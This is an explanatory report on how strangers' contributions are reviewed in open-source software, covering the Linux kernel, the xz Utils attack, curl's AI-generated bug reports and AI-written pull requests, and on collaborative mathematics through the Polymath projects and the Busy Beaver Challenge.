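In late November 2026 an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a site where anyone can set AI agents to work on a collection of mathematical problems. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve* (2026) reported about 60,000 problems and nearly 2,000 solutions already verified in Lean. Two days later, on 1 December, International Business Times UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) reported a total of 2,616 solutions. Even at half an hour each, checking whether they were new and answered the intended questions would take one person about 33 weeks of full-time reading.

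## Code review and maintainers in open-source software

Open-source software projects were dealing with unsolicited work from strangers long before the Erdős site did. Anyone can read an open-source program's code, change it, and propose the change to the maintainers, who review contributions and decide which to accept. Contributors need no job or degree. An unknown programmer can often get a competent stranger to review their work line by line within days.

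### One bug fix from start to finish

A newcomer to an open-source project has a good deal to do before anyone else sees her code. Suppose a user of a calendar program finds that it loses appointments on 29 February. She first reads the project's contribution guide, which explains how to build the program, run its tests and lay out the code. Then she searches the public list of reported problems, called issues, to see whether somebody is already working on this one. If she had no bug of her own, she could pick an issue that the maintainers had labelled as suitable for beginners. *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024), based on 97 survey responses and follow-up interviews, divides a newcomer's path to a first contribution into 16 steps.

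She corrects her own copy and adds a test that creates an appointment on 29 February 2028 and checks that it appears. Then she opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows every line she has added or removed. Continuous integration software automatically runs all the project's tests on it. An older test fails because her code treats every fourth year as a leap year, and 2100 will not be one. She fixes this before a maintainer looks at the change.

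When the tests pass, a maintainer reads the change and comments on one line. The project already has a function that recognises leap years, so the contributor should use that instead of writing another. No test would have caught this, since both versions give the right answer. The contributor revises the code, the tests run again, and the maintainer merges the change, which makes it part of the program.

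### The Linux kernel's chain of maintainers

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. It is far too large for one group to review everything. About 2,000 developers contribute each year, and a typical release contains around 13,000 changes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*.

Kernel developers send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists instead of opening pull requests. The guide recommends discussing the design there first, which can save a lot of rewriting. Other developers then comment on the patch. If it passes this review, the maintainer of the relevant subsystem, such as networking or memory management, accepts it into a separate copy of the kernel. Another copy, linux-next, combines the work of all the subsystems so that developers can see whether their patches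 conflict. Every two or three months, a "merge window" opens for about two weeks, and the maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, to merge the patches they have collected. Six to ten weeks of fixes follow before the release.

Only Torvalds can merge patches into the main version, but he chooses very few of them himself: 112 out of more than 9,500 for one release. He mostly relies on the subsystem maintainers, who may in turn rely on others. The networking maintainers, for example, take in patches that the wireless networking maintainers have already accepted. This "chain of trust" rarely has more than two or three links. A newcomer therefore has to convince the right maintainer, who is listed in a public file, and writing to Torvalds instead would usually fail. Patches with no obvious maintainer can go through Andrew Morton, a senior developer whose collection supplies 5 to 10%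 of the changes in a typical cycle.

None of this guarantees a quick answer. Most maintainers have other jobs, and the guide tells authors to keep updating and resending patches that have met no objections but remain unmerged. A large or controversial change can take years. The main mailing list can carry 500 messages a day, and some of them are rude.

Beginners often start by submitting spelling corrections, which experienced developers increasingly regard as noise. Morton advises beginners to make sure the kernel runs perfectly on every machine they can access, and to work with others to fix whatever goes wrong. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this work earns respect as well as experience.

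### From accepted changes to reviewing rights

Maintainers get to know a contributor through a series of small changes. Someone whose fixes are usually sound, and who answers comments and comes back to fix their own mistakes, may start reviewing other people's changes and later get permission to merge them. Some projects decide this formally. In Apache Software Foundation projects, for example, existing members vote on whether to give a contributor direct access to the code.

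The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) defines a new contributor to Godot, a free game engine, as someone with three or fewer merged pull requests. New contributors need explicit permission to add features or do major restructuring, so that they first learn the code and get to know the maintainers through bug fixes and documentation.

Unlike a supervisor, a maintainer has no duty to read a newcomer's work, but reads it because the program needs the repair and somebody on the project would otherwise have to write it. The maintainer only has to judge whether forty lines of code do what the author intended and fit in with the rest, not whether the author is talented or has chosen a worthwhile career. Tests have usually caught the most obvious failures by then. Review comments refer to particular lines, so a beginner knows what to change, and they stay public, so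 the next person to make the same mistake may find the answer by searching.

Maintainers' criticism is narrow, however. A maintainer will explain why a patch doesn't suit the project, but has no reason to help a stranger decide which problems to work on for the next three years. Someone who proposes a complete redesign may get little response, as happened when Ramanujan wrote to the mathematicians Baker and Hobson.

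### Who stays and what puts people off

Most newcomers do not become regular contributors. In *More Common Than You Think* (2016), Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa studied 275 well-known projects and found that 49% of contributors had made only one change. Together they made less than 2% of all changes. Many had probably fixed the one thing that bothered them and had no reason to return. In *Why Do Newcomers Abandon Open Source Software Projects?* (2013), Steinmacher and colleagues used five years of messages to follow newcomers to Hadoop Common, part of a system for processing large datasets. Fewer than 20% became long-term contributors.

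Researchers disagree about how much the first response matters. *Joining Free/Open Source Software Communities* (Jensen, King and Kuechler, 2011) found that nearly 80% of newcomers' first messages to project mailing lists received a reply, and that people who got one within 48 hours were more likely to participate later. In the Hadoop study, who answered and the kind of answer they gave seemed to influence whether newcomers stayed, but there was no evidence that getting no answer drove them away. Both studies are observational, and people who ask clear questions may get faster replies and also be more likely to stay anyway. The tone of first responses may vary less than newcomers fear. Preliminary work for *Does the First-Response Matter for Future Contributions?* (Assavakamhaenghan, Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues, 2021) found that first responses to first contributions were mainly neutral.

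Zhou and Mockus (2012), in *What Make Long Term Contributors*, found that newcomers to the Mozilla and GNOME projects who started by commenting on an existing issue, or who got at least one of their reported issues fixed, had more than twice the odds of becoming long-term contributors. This too may partly reflect who those newcomers already were.

For *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers*, Steinmacher and colleagues (2015) compiled a list of 58 barriers, partly from interviews with 36 developers from 14 projects. Only 13 were social, such as impolite answers or having nobody to ask for help. Many of the others were practical. Newcomers could not build the program on their own computers, could not find a suitable task, or followed outdated instructions. A project can fix a bad installation guide once for everyone, which is much easier than finding each newcomer a mentor.

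### An exhausted maintainer and a patient stranger

Much of this reviewing is unpaid. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024 and found that 60% were not paid for their work and 60% had quit or considered quitting. The shares may be lower among maintainers in general, because Tidelift had a commercial interest in the problem and respondents chose to take part.

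An attack on xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, showed how dangerous this can be. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years with little help. According to a 2024 timeline by the programmer Russ Cox, an account named Jia Tan began sending patches in October 2021. The next spring, other accounts complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add a maintainer. Investigators suspect that these accounts were part of the attack. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that xz was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By March 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

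In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected computers through the program that handles remote logins. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public code that a reviewer would normally read. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most people use.

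Jia Tan had earned release rights in the normal way, by contributing useful patches and gradually taking on more responsibility. This gradual process made the attack take more than two years, but it could not reveal what the person behind the account wanted. Collin also had no colleague to check the new maintainer's releases. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious releases in this attack and in the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through JavaScript packages, came from accounts that projects already trusted. Limits on strangers' contributions would not have stopped these releases. Chiang argues that projects need more review capacity and better control over who has which permissions.

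### curl and the AI-written reports

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has described in unusual detail how AI has affected its reviewers. Most of his figures concern reports of security flaws, which differ from pull requests because a reporter only has to point out a problem, while the maintainers have to confirm and fix it.

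The curl project began paying for valid reports of security flaws in April 2019. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), it had received almost 600 reports by September 2025, and someone on its seven-person security team usually gave a first response within an hour. But language models had made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated material) and that only about 5% of all submissions described real vulnerabilities.

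Stenberg estimated that each report took up three or four people for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours on reports for every real vulnerability it learns about.

LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported in February 2026 that Stenberg had tried several remedies. He added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project therefore stopped paying for reports at the end of January, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

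Within weeks the worthless reports had almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and that almost every report now involved AI. The main reason is probably that AI models had become much better at finding real flaws, though ending the payments may also have helped. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and not all of those projects had recently ended a bounty.

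The reports improved, but so many more arrived that the team got no rest. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that by May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. For several days in October about ten arrived daily, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at the low end of his earlier estimate, that is 15 hours of work a day. The project could not ignore the reports either. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that refusing to fix a real vulnerability because an AI system found it would leave users exposed.

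On 26 October curl began handling reports of less serious vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that each report will take as much work as before, but more people can share it. Anyone can now comment on whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is, and help check the fix before its release. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws. Reports at the two highest severity levels stay private, but over 90% of recent submissions fell below those levels.

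The public volunteers will have plenty to do. On 5 November, a scanning service that curl had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent a single automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service rated 44 of them as low severity. It also supplied ways to reproduce the problems and suggested fixes for many of them, so the team at least had something to test.

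### Pull requests closed without an explanation

AI-written pull requests have not improved as clearly as curl's security reports. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) studied 294 widely used projects and found that pull requests rose after 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell. The share fell most for people who contributed only once. Their work may have got worse, or maintainers may have become less willing to read it, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate.

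For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as slop. The first dated from July 2024, and the monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026. Only 76 projects had any, and two of them accounted for about 42% of the total. Other projects may close such requests without using the word, so the true number is probably much higher.

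Maintainers rejected nearly all of these, as the label would suggest, and half of the rejections came within about six and a half hours. When they gave reasons, the most common were that the author had broken the project's rules on AI or that the change made no sense. In 117 cases they simply said that it looked AI-generated. They gave no reason in another 439 cases, 339 of which were in the two projects with the most slop. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, though maintainers may also have a policy of not replying.

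This is bad for a beginner whose clumsy but honest work gets the same label. Only about 4% of the authors protested, which suggests that few felt wronged, but a discouraged newcomer may not bother to complain. Reviewers also lose motivation. The Godot Foundation writes that volunteers find the tedious work of reviewing rewarding when they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer. They find it much harder to justify spending their free time on comments that someone will only paste into a chatbot.

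Coding agents could also take over the small tasks newcomers used to learn from. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), organisers of unitaryHACK, an event where people contribute to quantum-computing software, report that unverified AI contributions have already shifted maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing.

### Vouching for strangers

Some projects have responded by banning AI-generated work. The tracker Open Source Says No listed 22 of them on 11 November 2026, including Servo, a web browser engine. Godot bans autonomous agents and substantial pieces of AI-written code, but allows small aids such as code completion. These bans rely heavily on contributors being honest. Only 14% of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed the use of AI from the start, and AI-written code becomes harder for maintainers to recognize as models improve.

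A limit on quantity is easier to enforce. In October curl reduced the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. The limit hardly affects someone who sends careful work, but someone whose agent produces ten changes an hour has to wait.

Other projects decide whom to read before looking at the work. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lists the people a project's existing contributors have approved. According to Willison (2026), people not on the list cannot contribute, and contributors can "denounce" someone to block them. Each project decides what a person must do to be approved. Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. GitHub now also lets projects limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off completely.

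Vouching resembles the endorsement that arXiv requires from new authors, and it has the same drawback that a stranger first has to get to know somebody, perhaps by discussing an issue or helping other users. Previously, a good patch was enough. The new requirement is a small obstacle for someone already active in the project's forum and a larger one for someone who has only found a bug. The good contributors it keeps out will be hard to count. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that a project that turns pull requests off altogether disappears from every later sample of them.

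### What payment has achieved

There is only weak evidence that money relieves overloaded maintainers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Who, What, Why and How?*, studied 8,028 maintainers who used GitHub Sponsors, a service through which users can donate to developers. Activity rose only slightly and briefly after donations, and most maintainers received less than they had hoped for. Tidelift reported that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. However, Tidelift paid its own maintainers partly to follow such practices, and larger, better-run projects may also attract money more easily.

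The team behind ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, tried paying people outside the team for useful contributions. It set aside $1,000 a month at first, and later 10% of the project's income. *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) reports that the project paid out $51,180 between 2022 and 2025, nearly half of it in 2025. Most first-time contributors hadn't known about the money, so it can't have been what brought them in. The team believes it encouraged some to return, and several eventually joined the team, but there was no comparison group to show whether they would have done so anyway.

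ESLint ended the scheme in November 2026, although it could still afford to run it. The team had decided not to pay for AI-generated work, and then spent more and more time trying to identify it. Outsiders made this worse by combing through the monthly payment reports and privately warning the team about contributors they suspected.

ESLint and curl both paid for submissions when these were becoming plentiful but reviewers' time was still scarce. Paying reviewers makes more sense now. The Godot Foundation calls review the largest bottleneck in its project and wants to give people more incentive to do it. But a good reviewer has to know the code well, and projects have usually gained reviewers by spending years correcting strangers' early patches.

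## Polymath projects and mathematics done in blog comments

Open-source projects can use strangers' work because a large program divides into pieces that people can write and test separately. Many problems in mathematics do not divide this way. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve such a problem together. He called the experiment Polymath and invited anyone to take part in the comments.

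### Small, unfinished ideas

Gowers proposed twelve ground rules, which became fifteen after several days of discussion. Above all, he wanted people to post small ideas before working them out. According to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, an article about the project, each comment was to express a single idea, or just the germ of one, as clearly as possible. Participants were to put off technical work until they clearly needed it, and to avoid comments that required thinking with pencil and paper. Gowers hoped for a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard". In *But this is blog maths*, the sociologist of mathematics Barany (2010) found that people treated the ban on private calculation more as a guiding principle than a strict rule.

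Posting half-formed ideas can save time, as Gowers explained in Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*. A line of reasoning that looks promising to one expert may look obviously hopeless to another, who can save the first from spending months on it. Gowers also thought there was little danger of losing credit, since the comments would show where each idea came from, as he told Browne in *A puzzle went unsolved for 80 years*. But participants had to be willing to make mistakes in front of famous colleagues, and Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician who took part, told Browne that this doesn't suit everybody.

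### Losing at noughts and crosses

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem for the first project, and compared it to playing noughts and crosses alone and trying to lose. The nine two-digit strings made of 1s, 2s and 3s fill a three-by-three grid, with 11, 12 and 13 in the top row, 21, 22 and 23 in the middle, and 31, 32 and 33 at the bottom. A "combinatorial line" comes from a template with at least one *x*, where *x* stands for 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The template 2*x* gives the middle row, *x*3 the right-hand column, and *xx* the diagonal 11, 22, 33. No template gives the other diagonal, so it does not count as a line.

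You can choose at most six of these strings without completing a line. Leaving out 11, 23 and 32 puts a gap in every line, and seven is impossible because each of the three rows has to lose at least one string. The largest possible share is therefore two thirds. It falls slowly as the strings get longer, to 52 out of 81 for four digits and 450 out of 729 for six, or about 62%. If *c*(*n*, *k*) is the largest number of strings of length *n*, made from *k* symbols, that you can choose without completing a line, the theorem states that

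*c*(*n*, *k*)/*k*ⁿ → 0 as *n* → ∞.

In other words, once the strings are long enough, even a tiny share of them must contain a line.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 using ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof for strings of three symbols, or an explanation of why the approach he had in mind would fail. Participants at least knew that the statement was true, so they didn't risk spending weeks trying to prove something false.

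### From comments to a paper

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February with 38 observations. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer on open science whose ideas had prompted the experiment, set up a wiki for it. In *Introduction to the Polymath Project*, Nielsen counted 24 comments in the first day from six people: four mathematics professors, a graduate student and a schoolteacher.

*How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011) reports that after every hundred comments or so, Gowers or Terence Tao summarised the discussion and turned loose suggestions into precise statements. The wiki collected these summaries and background material. Comments were numbered so that people could refer to them, and each new thread started at a new multiple of 100. On 24 February Gowers announced that he had "got it" but had to give a lecture before posting the details, which would be comment 812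 if nobody else had commented by then.

Tao had meanwhile started a separate discussion on his own blog about exact values of *c*(*n*, 3) for short strings. This was one of the few ways participants managed to divide the work.

On 10 March, after 37 days, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The participants had found a proof for any number of symbols, not just three, by a different route from the one he had suggested. Writing it up took much longer, because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. They posted the paper that October under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath, whose initials refer to the theorem. Tao's thread led to a second paper.

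### Who did the work

Nielsen counted 27 people and about 800 mathematical comments up to the announcement. Other researchers included more of the discussion, and one count found 39 contributors and 1,228 comments, while another found 118 participants and 1,867 posts. All these figures overstate how widely the work was shared. Scientific American reported that six people did most of it, all of them professional mathematicians and "usual suspects" in the field. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but in a remark quoted in *The Polymath project* (Nielsen 2009), he wrote that the number settled down to a handful, "all of whom I knew personally".

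Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, are more positive about small contributors. They found that a few people wrote most of the comments but that almost everyone wrote something influential. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, explain that Cranshaw and Kittur measured influence by treating a comment as important if it was a milestone on the project's official timeline or contributed to one, if it prompted many replies, or if it usefully linked other comments. Importance did not correlate with the commenter's seniority, which Cranshaw and Kittur estimated from citation counts.

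This is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because a contributor with few citations may be a graduate student at a good university, who is hardly an outsider. Tao, one of the project's leaders, also led the work on the timeline, so he helped decide which contributions counted as milestones.

Jason Dyer, a schoolteacher, is the best-known amateur in the project. He could not follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on Fujimura's problem, which is to remove as few coins as possible from a triangular arrangement so that no three of the remaining coins form an equilateral triangle. With ten coins, the minimum is four.

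The puzzle seemed relevant because you can sort strings by how many 1s, 2s and 3s they contain. Two-digit strings fall into six groups, which can be represented by six coins arranged in a triangle. The three strings in any combinatorial line correspond to three coins that form a triangle. Removing the coin for two 1s and the coin for one 2 and one 3 leaves no complete triangle. These two coins represent the strings 11, 23 and 32, the same three as before.

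The puzzle did not bear on the main proof in the way Dyer and others had expected, but Aron writes that exploring it still let Dyer contribute significantly. Dyer also wrote a plain explanation of the theorem, which the mathematician Edmund Harriss praised in *Polymath* (2009). Dyer told Aron that he had not previously thought any unsolved problem was approachable, and that taking part had made him more confident. He later left teaching to work for Brilliant.org, a mathematics and science learning app, where he organised small Polymath projects for its members.

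People also had to hear about the project in time. Barany had a mathematics degree and was studying at Cambridge while Gowers ran the project there, but he didn't hear about it until July. Nearly all the core members had joined very early, and latecomers had to read hundreds of technical comments in sequence before they could say anything useful.

### A test for influential posts

Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied five projects to see whether occasional contributors changed the direction of the work. They used a dictionary of about 25,000 mathematical terms to reduce each post to the terms it contained. They measured the similarity of two posts as the number of terms the posts share divided by the number that appear in either. If one post mentions primes, sieves and density, and another mentions primes, sieves and integrals,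 they share two of four terms, so their similarity is 0.5.

An innovative post, by this test, differs from what came before and resembles what comes after. If ν is a post's average similarity to earlier posts, with more distant ones counting for less, and ξ is its average similarity to later ones, its score is

*I* = −ξ log ν.

If two posts both have ξ = 0.1, one with ν = 0.01 because it introduced new terms scores about 0.46, and one with ν = 0.1 scores about 0.23.

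Gargiulo and colleagues classed the top quarter of posts as innovative, then checked whether each group of contributors had written more of these posts than expected from its total number of posts.

| Project | Participants | Posts | Group with the most innovative posts, relative to expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: density Hales-Jewett theorem | 118 | 1,867 | Most active |
| 4: finding primes without using chance | 63 | 545 | Most active |
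| 5: Erdős discrepancy problem | 107 | 2,586 | Occasional |
| 8: gaps between primes | 199 | 3,363 | Most active |
| 15: de Bruijn-Newman constant | 57 | 1,021 | Next most active |

In four of the projects, the top tenth of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts, and in project 4 the top fifth did. So even in project 5, occasional contributors may have written only a minority of the innovative posts, although they wrote more than their share.

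The test measures changes in vocabulary, not progress. A comment that used familiar terms to point out a fatal error would get a low score, while a comment could score well by starting a popular line of work that led nowhere. The data also don't record people's jobs, so a professor who posts twice counts as an occasional contributor.

Gargiulo and colleagues also compared the replies with 100 random simulations in which each person was as active as in the real discussion. The most active people replied to one another more often than in the simulations, and occasional contributors also replied more often to one another. The result held when the researchers counted people who posted on the same topic at about the same time instead of direct replies. An outsider could therefore post a comment where Tao would probably see it, but was less likely to get an answer from the leading contributors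 than if replies had depended only on how active each person was.

Occasional contributors may still have helped indirectly. When twice as many people were active, there were about 2.8 times as many posts, and the most active members wrote more on days when more occasional contributors were present. Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that the occasional contributors made the most active members more productive, but an exciting development could just as well have led both groups to post more.

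### Research problems and olympiad problems

Tao also ran four "mini-polymaths", in which people jointly solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Participants could trust that each problem had a solution requiring no advanced mathematics. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the mini-polymaths with the research projects. Dozens of people had taken part in both, so the differences between the two are probably not due only to who joined.

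A smaller group dominated the discussions in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths, which worked on olympiad problems. This fits the idea that advanced knowledge keeps newcomers out, but olympiad problems also take much less time, so a few people have less opportunity to dominate. Comments arrived faster overall in the mini-polymaths, but the fastest exchanges were in the research projects.

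Kloumann and colleagues then tested whether programs or people could recognise a breakthrough from the comments themselves. Their best programs did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but the task was hard for both. A newcomer reading a long thread would find it at least as hard to tell which comments mattered, which is why the summaries by Gowers and Tao were so useful.

### What became of sixteen projects

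The Polymath wiki lists sixteen numbered projects that began between 2009 and 2018, and marks numbers 1, 4, 8 and 14 as having published results. Gargiulo and colleagues add number 15, so at least five of the sixteen produced papers of their own. Participants in number 14 took five days to solve its problem, which was about measuring lengths in algebraic structures called groups.

Project 8 had the most participants of the five that Gargiulo and colleagues studied. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart, and by 2014 the participants had lowered that number to 246 with the help of a new method by James Maynard. The current best bound was easy to understand and gave everyone a common score to improve. Pease and colleagues report that Tao thought the usual flood of small papers might have taken years to get as far.

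Project 5 worked on a conjecture by Erdős about endless sequences of +1s and −1s. Suppose you keep a running total of every term in such a sequence, another of every second term, another of every third, and so on. Erdős conjectured that these totals can never all stay within a fixed limit. If the signs alternate, for example, the total of all the terms never goes beyond 1, but every second term is the same, so their total grows forever. The participants had given up by the end of 2012. In 2015 Tao proved the conjecture using some of their results, after a reader's comment on his blog suggested a connection with his recent work.

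Others ended without a proof, including Project 11, which spent a year on a conjecture about families of sets. Pease and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of a mathematical breakthrough, not to the format. Barany puts more weight on participation, writing that later projects succeeded or failed depending on whether organisers and contributors kept devoting time to them. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people drift away when they stop making progress, which slows the work further. Tao also doubted that the method suited famous conjectures, because experts already know the dead ends that a crowd would otherwise help them avoid.

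Gowers told Browne that mathematicians get little professional reward for a small contribution to a project with many participants. A shared pseudonym makes this worse for someone without a job, who needs to show a prospective employer or funder what they did. The comments record each person's contribution, but someone has to read through them to find it.

The format was also useful for criticism. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, which would mean that computers can quickly check the answers to some problems they cannot quickly solve. Mathematicians and computer scientists collected their objections on the Polymath wiki. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective by participants in project 8, records a strong consensus that the errors were unlikely to be fixable. Deolalikar got expert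 criticism very quickly, unlike most strangers who send in such proofs, but he had an industrial research job and his subject was one of the most famous problems in the field.

### Well-known hosts and the projects of 2026

Gowers and Tao contributed mathematics and also did much of an editor's work. They chose which threads to open, judged which ideas deserved more effort, and explained where the discussion stood. Mersenne had also set problems and passed on the answers, but he did not have to solve them himself. One participant in the first project cheerfully complained that it was hard to keep up with the "pair of powerhouses".

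Tao told Aron that a moderator need not be a leading mathematician, only someone willing to spend time organising the discussion and keeping it coherent. He may be right about moderation, but a project also needs participants, and a well-known host helps to attract them. Cranshaw thought that graduate students joined partly for the chance to work with two Fields medallists, and Gowers later told Browne that a project usually needs a host with a large online following, which limits how many projects there can be. An unknown researcher might moderate a similar thread just as well and still attract no participants.

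The wiki lists no numbered project after April 2018. Tao's later Equational Theories Project replaced human moderators with a proof assistant, because moderators could not check contributions from a large crowd by hand. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a planned platform on which AI would manage discussions, contribute ideas and verify proofs. Gowers and Dyer are on the team.

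The work that mathematicians ask of public volunteers has also changed. In October 2026 four researchers launched a project in a guest post on Tao's blog to improve OpenAI's mathematical papers. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write that these papers can be hard to understand and can lack citations, and they invite students, professors and enthusiasts to revise them in a shared code repository. Unlike the first Polymath problem, this work is easy to divide, because one person can revise a single paper without following the rest. The organisers also sought volunteer reviewers, asking each to name the areas of mathematics they were competent to judge.

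## Mathematical collaborations in which software checks each contribution

The hosts of the Polymath projects had to read the comments, so a discussion could not grow much beyond what they could follow. Two later projects avoided this limit by asking for work that a computer could check. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, a group of mostly people without academic posts settled a question, open since the 1960s, about very small computer programs. In the Equational Theories Project, more than fifty people worked out how thousands of algebraic laws are related.

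### The fifth Busy Beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer. It works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and reads one cell at a time. At each step it writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and switches to one of a fixed number of states. A table lists what it does in each state. This machine has two:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
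|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, switch to B | write 1, move left, switch to B |
| B | write 1, move left, switch to A | write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. It writes a 1, moves right, writes another 1 and moves back. Because it now reads a 1 in state A, it moves left to a cell containing 0, where it writes a third 1. It moves left again, writes a fourth 1 and moves right. There it reads a 1 in state B and halts on its sixth step.

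No two-state machine that halts takes more than six steps. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined *S*(*n*) as the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that halts, so *S*(2) = 6. No single method can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, you could tell whether any *n*-state machine ever halts by checking whether it was still running after *S*(*n*) steps, and Alan Turing had shown that no general method can do that. People can still work out individual values, and by 1983 they had proved that *S*(3) = 21 and *S*(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps.

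Proving that this was the record required showing that every other five-state machine either halts by then or never halts. There are almost 17 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but many differ only in instructions that the machine never reaches, or in the names of the states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how to avoid most of these by starting with an empty table and filling in an instruction only when the machine needs it. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

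Some machines are easy to prove non-halting. For example, a machine that writes a 1 and moves right whenever it reads a 0, and halts only when it reads a 1, will never halt, because every cell ahead of it is still 0. Most of the project's methods extend this idea by looking for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. For some machines such a set is very hard to find. One runs for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, so watching it run would never have revealed the pattern.

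### Two solo attempts

In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that he said settled every five-state machine except 43. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. It gave the right answer for four states, which suggested that it worked, but other people could hardly tell whether it was correct for five.

Joachim Hertel made a second attempt a few years later and reported that his program left 1,000 machines undecided, 900 of which he had dealt with by hand. He explained his method, but as far as Blanchard and colleagues know, he published neither the code nor the 900 proofs. Even with the proofs, checking them at an hour each would have taken almost six months of full-time work. Harland (2026), in *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)*, argues that work of this kind should always include a description of the computation,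 its output and its code. Georgiev had also fallen short of this standard, by leaving out most of the description.

Even the accepted proof for four states required some trust. Allen Brady, who published it in 1983, examined long printouts of the last few machines and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop.

Much of Georgiev's work turned out to be right. The eventual proof used an improved version of one of his methods on about six million machines. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, and he had either listed each among his 43 or marked it as easy to prove by hand. Dan Briggs began analysing some of the 43 in 2010, but nobody organised an effort to check and finish Georgiev's work until 2022.

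### Rules for accepting a stranger's program

In March of that year Tristan Stérin, a computer scientist in Paris, launched bbchallenge.org, a website with a public database of the machines that still needed a proof and pictures of how each one behaved. Contributors wrote programs called deciders, which examine a machine and return one of three results: halts, never halts or unknown. No decider can work for every machine, so people tried to write ones that recognised large families. Everyone could follow the project's progress by the number of machines left.

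The project accepted a decider only after someone else had independently reimplemented it and got matching results. For example, after Justin Blanchard contributed a method called Finite Automata Reduction, Tony Guilfoyle reproduced it in C++ and Stérin in Python. A decider's author also had to supply a proof, in ordinary mathematical prose, that the method was correct. These two requirements caught different mistakes. A second program would probably expose a programming error, but if the method itself was wrong, both programs could give the same wrong answer.

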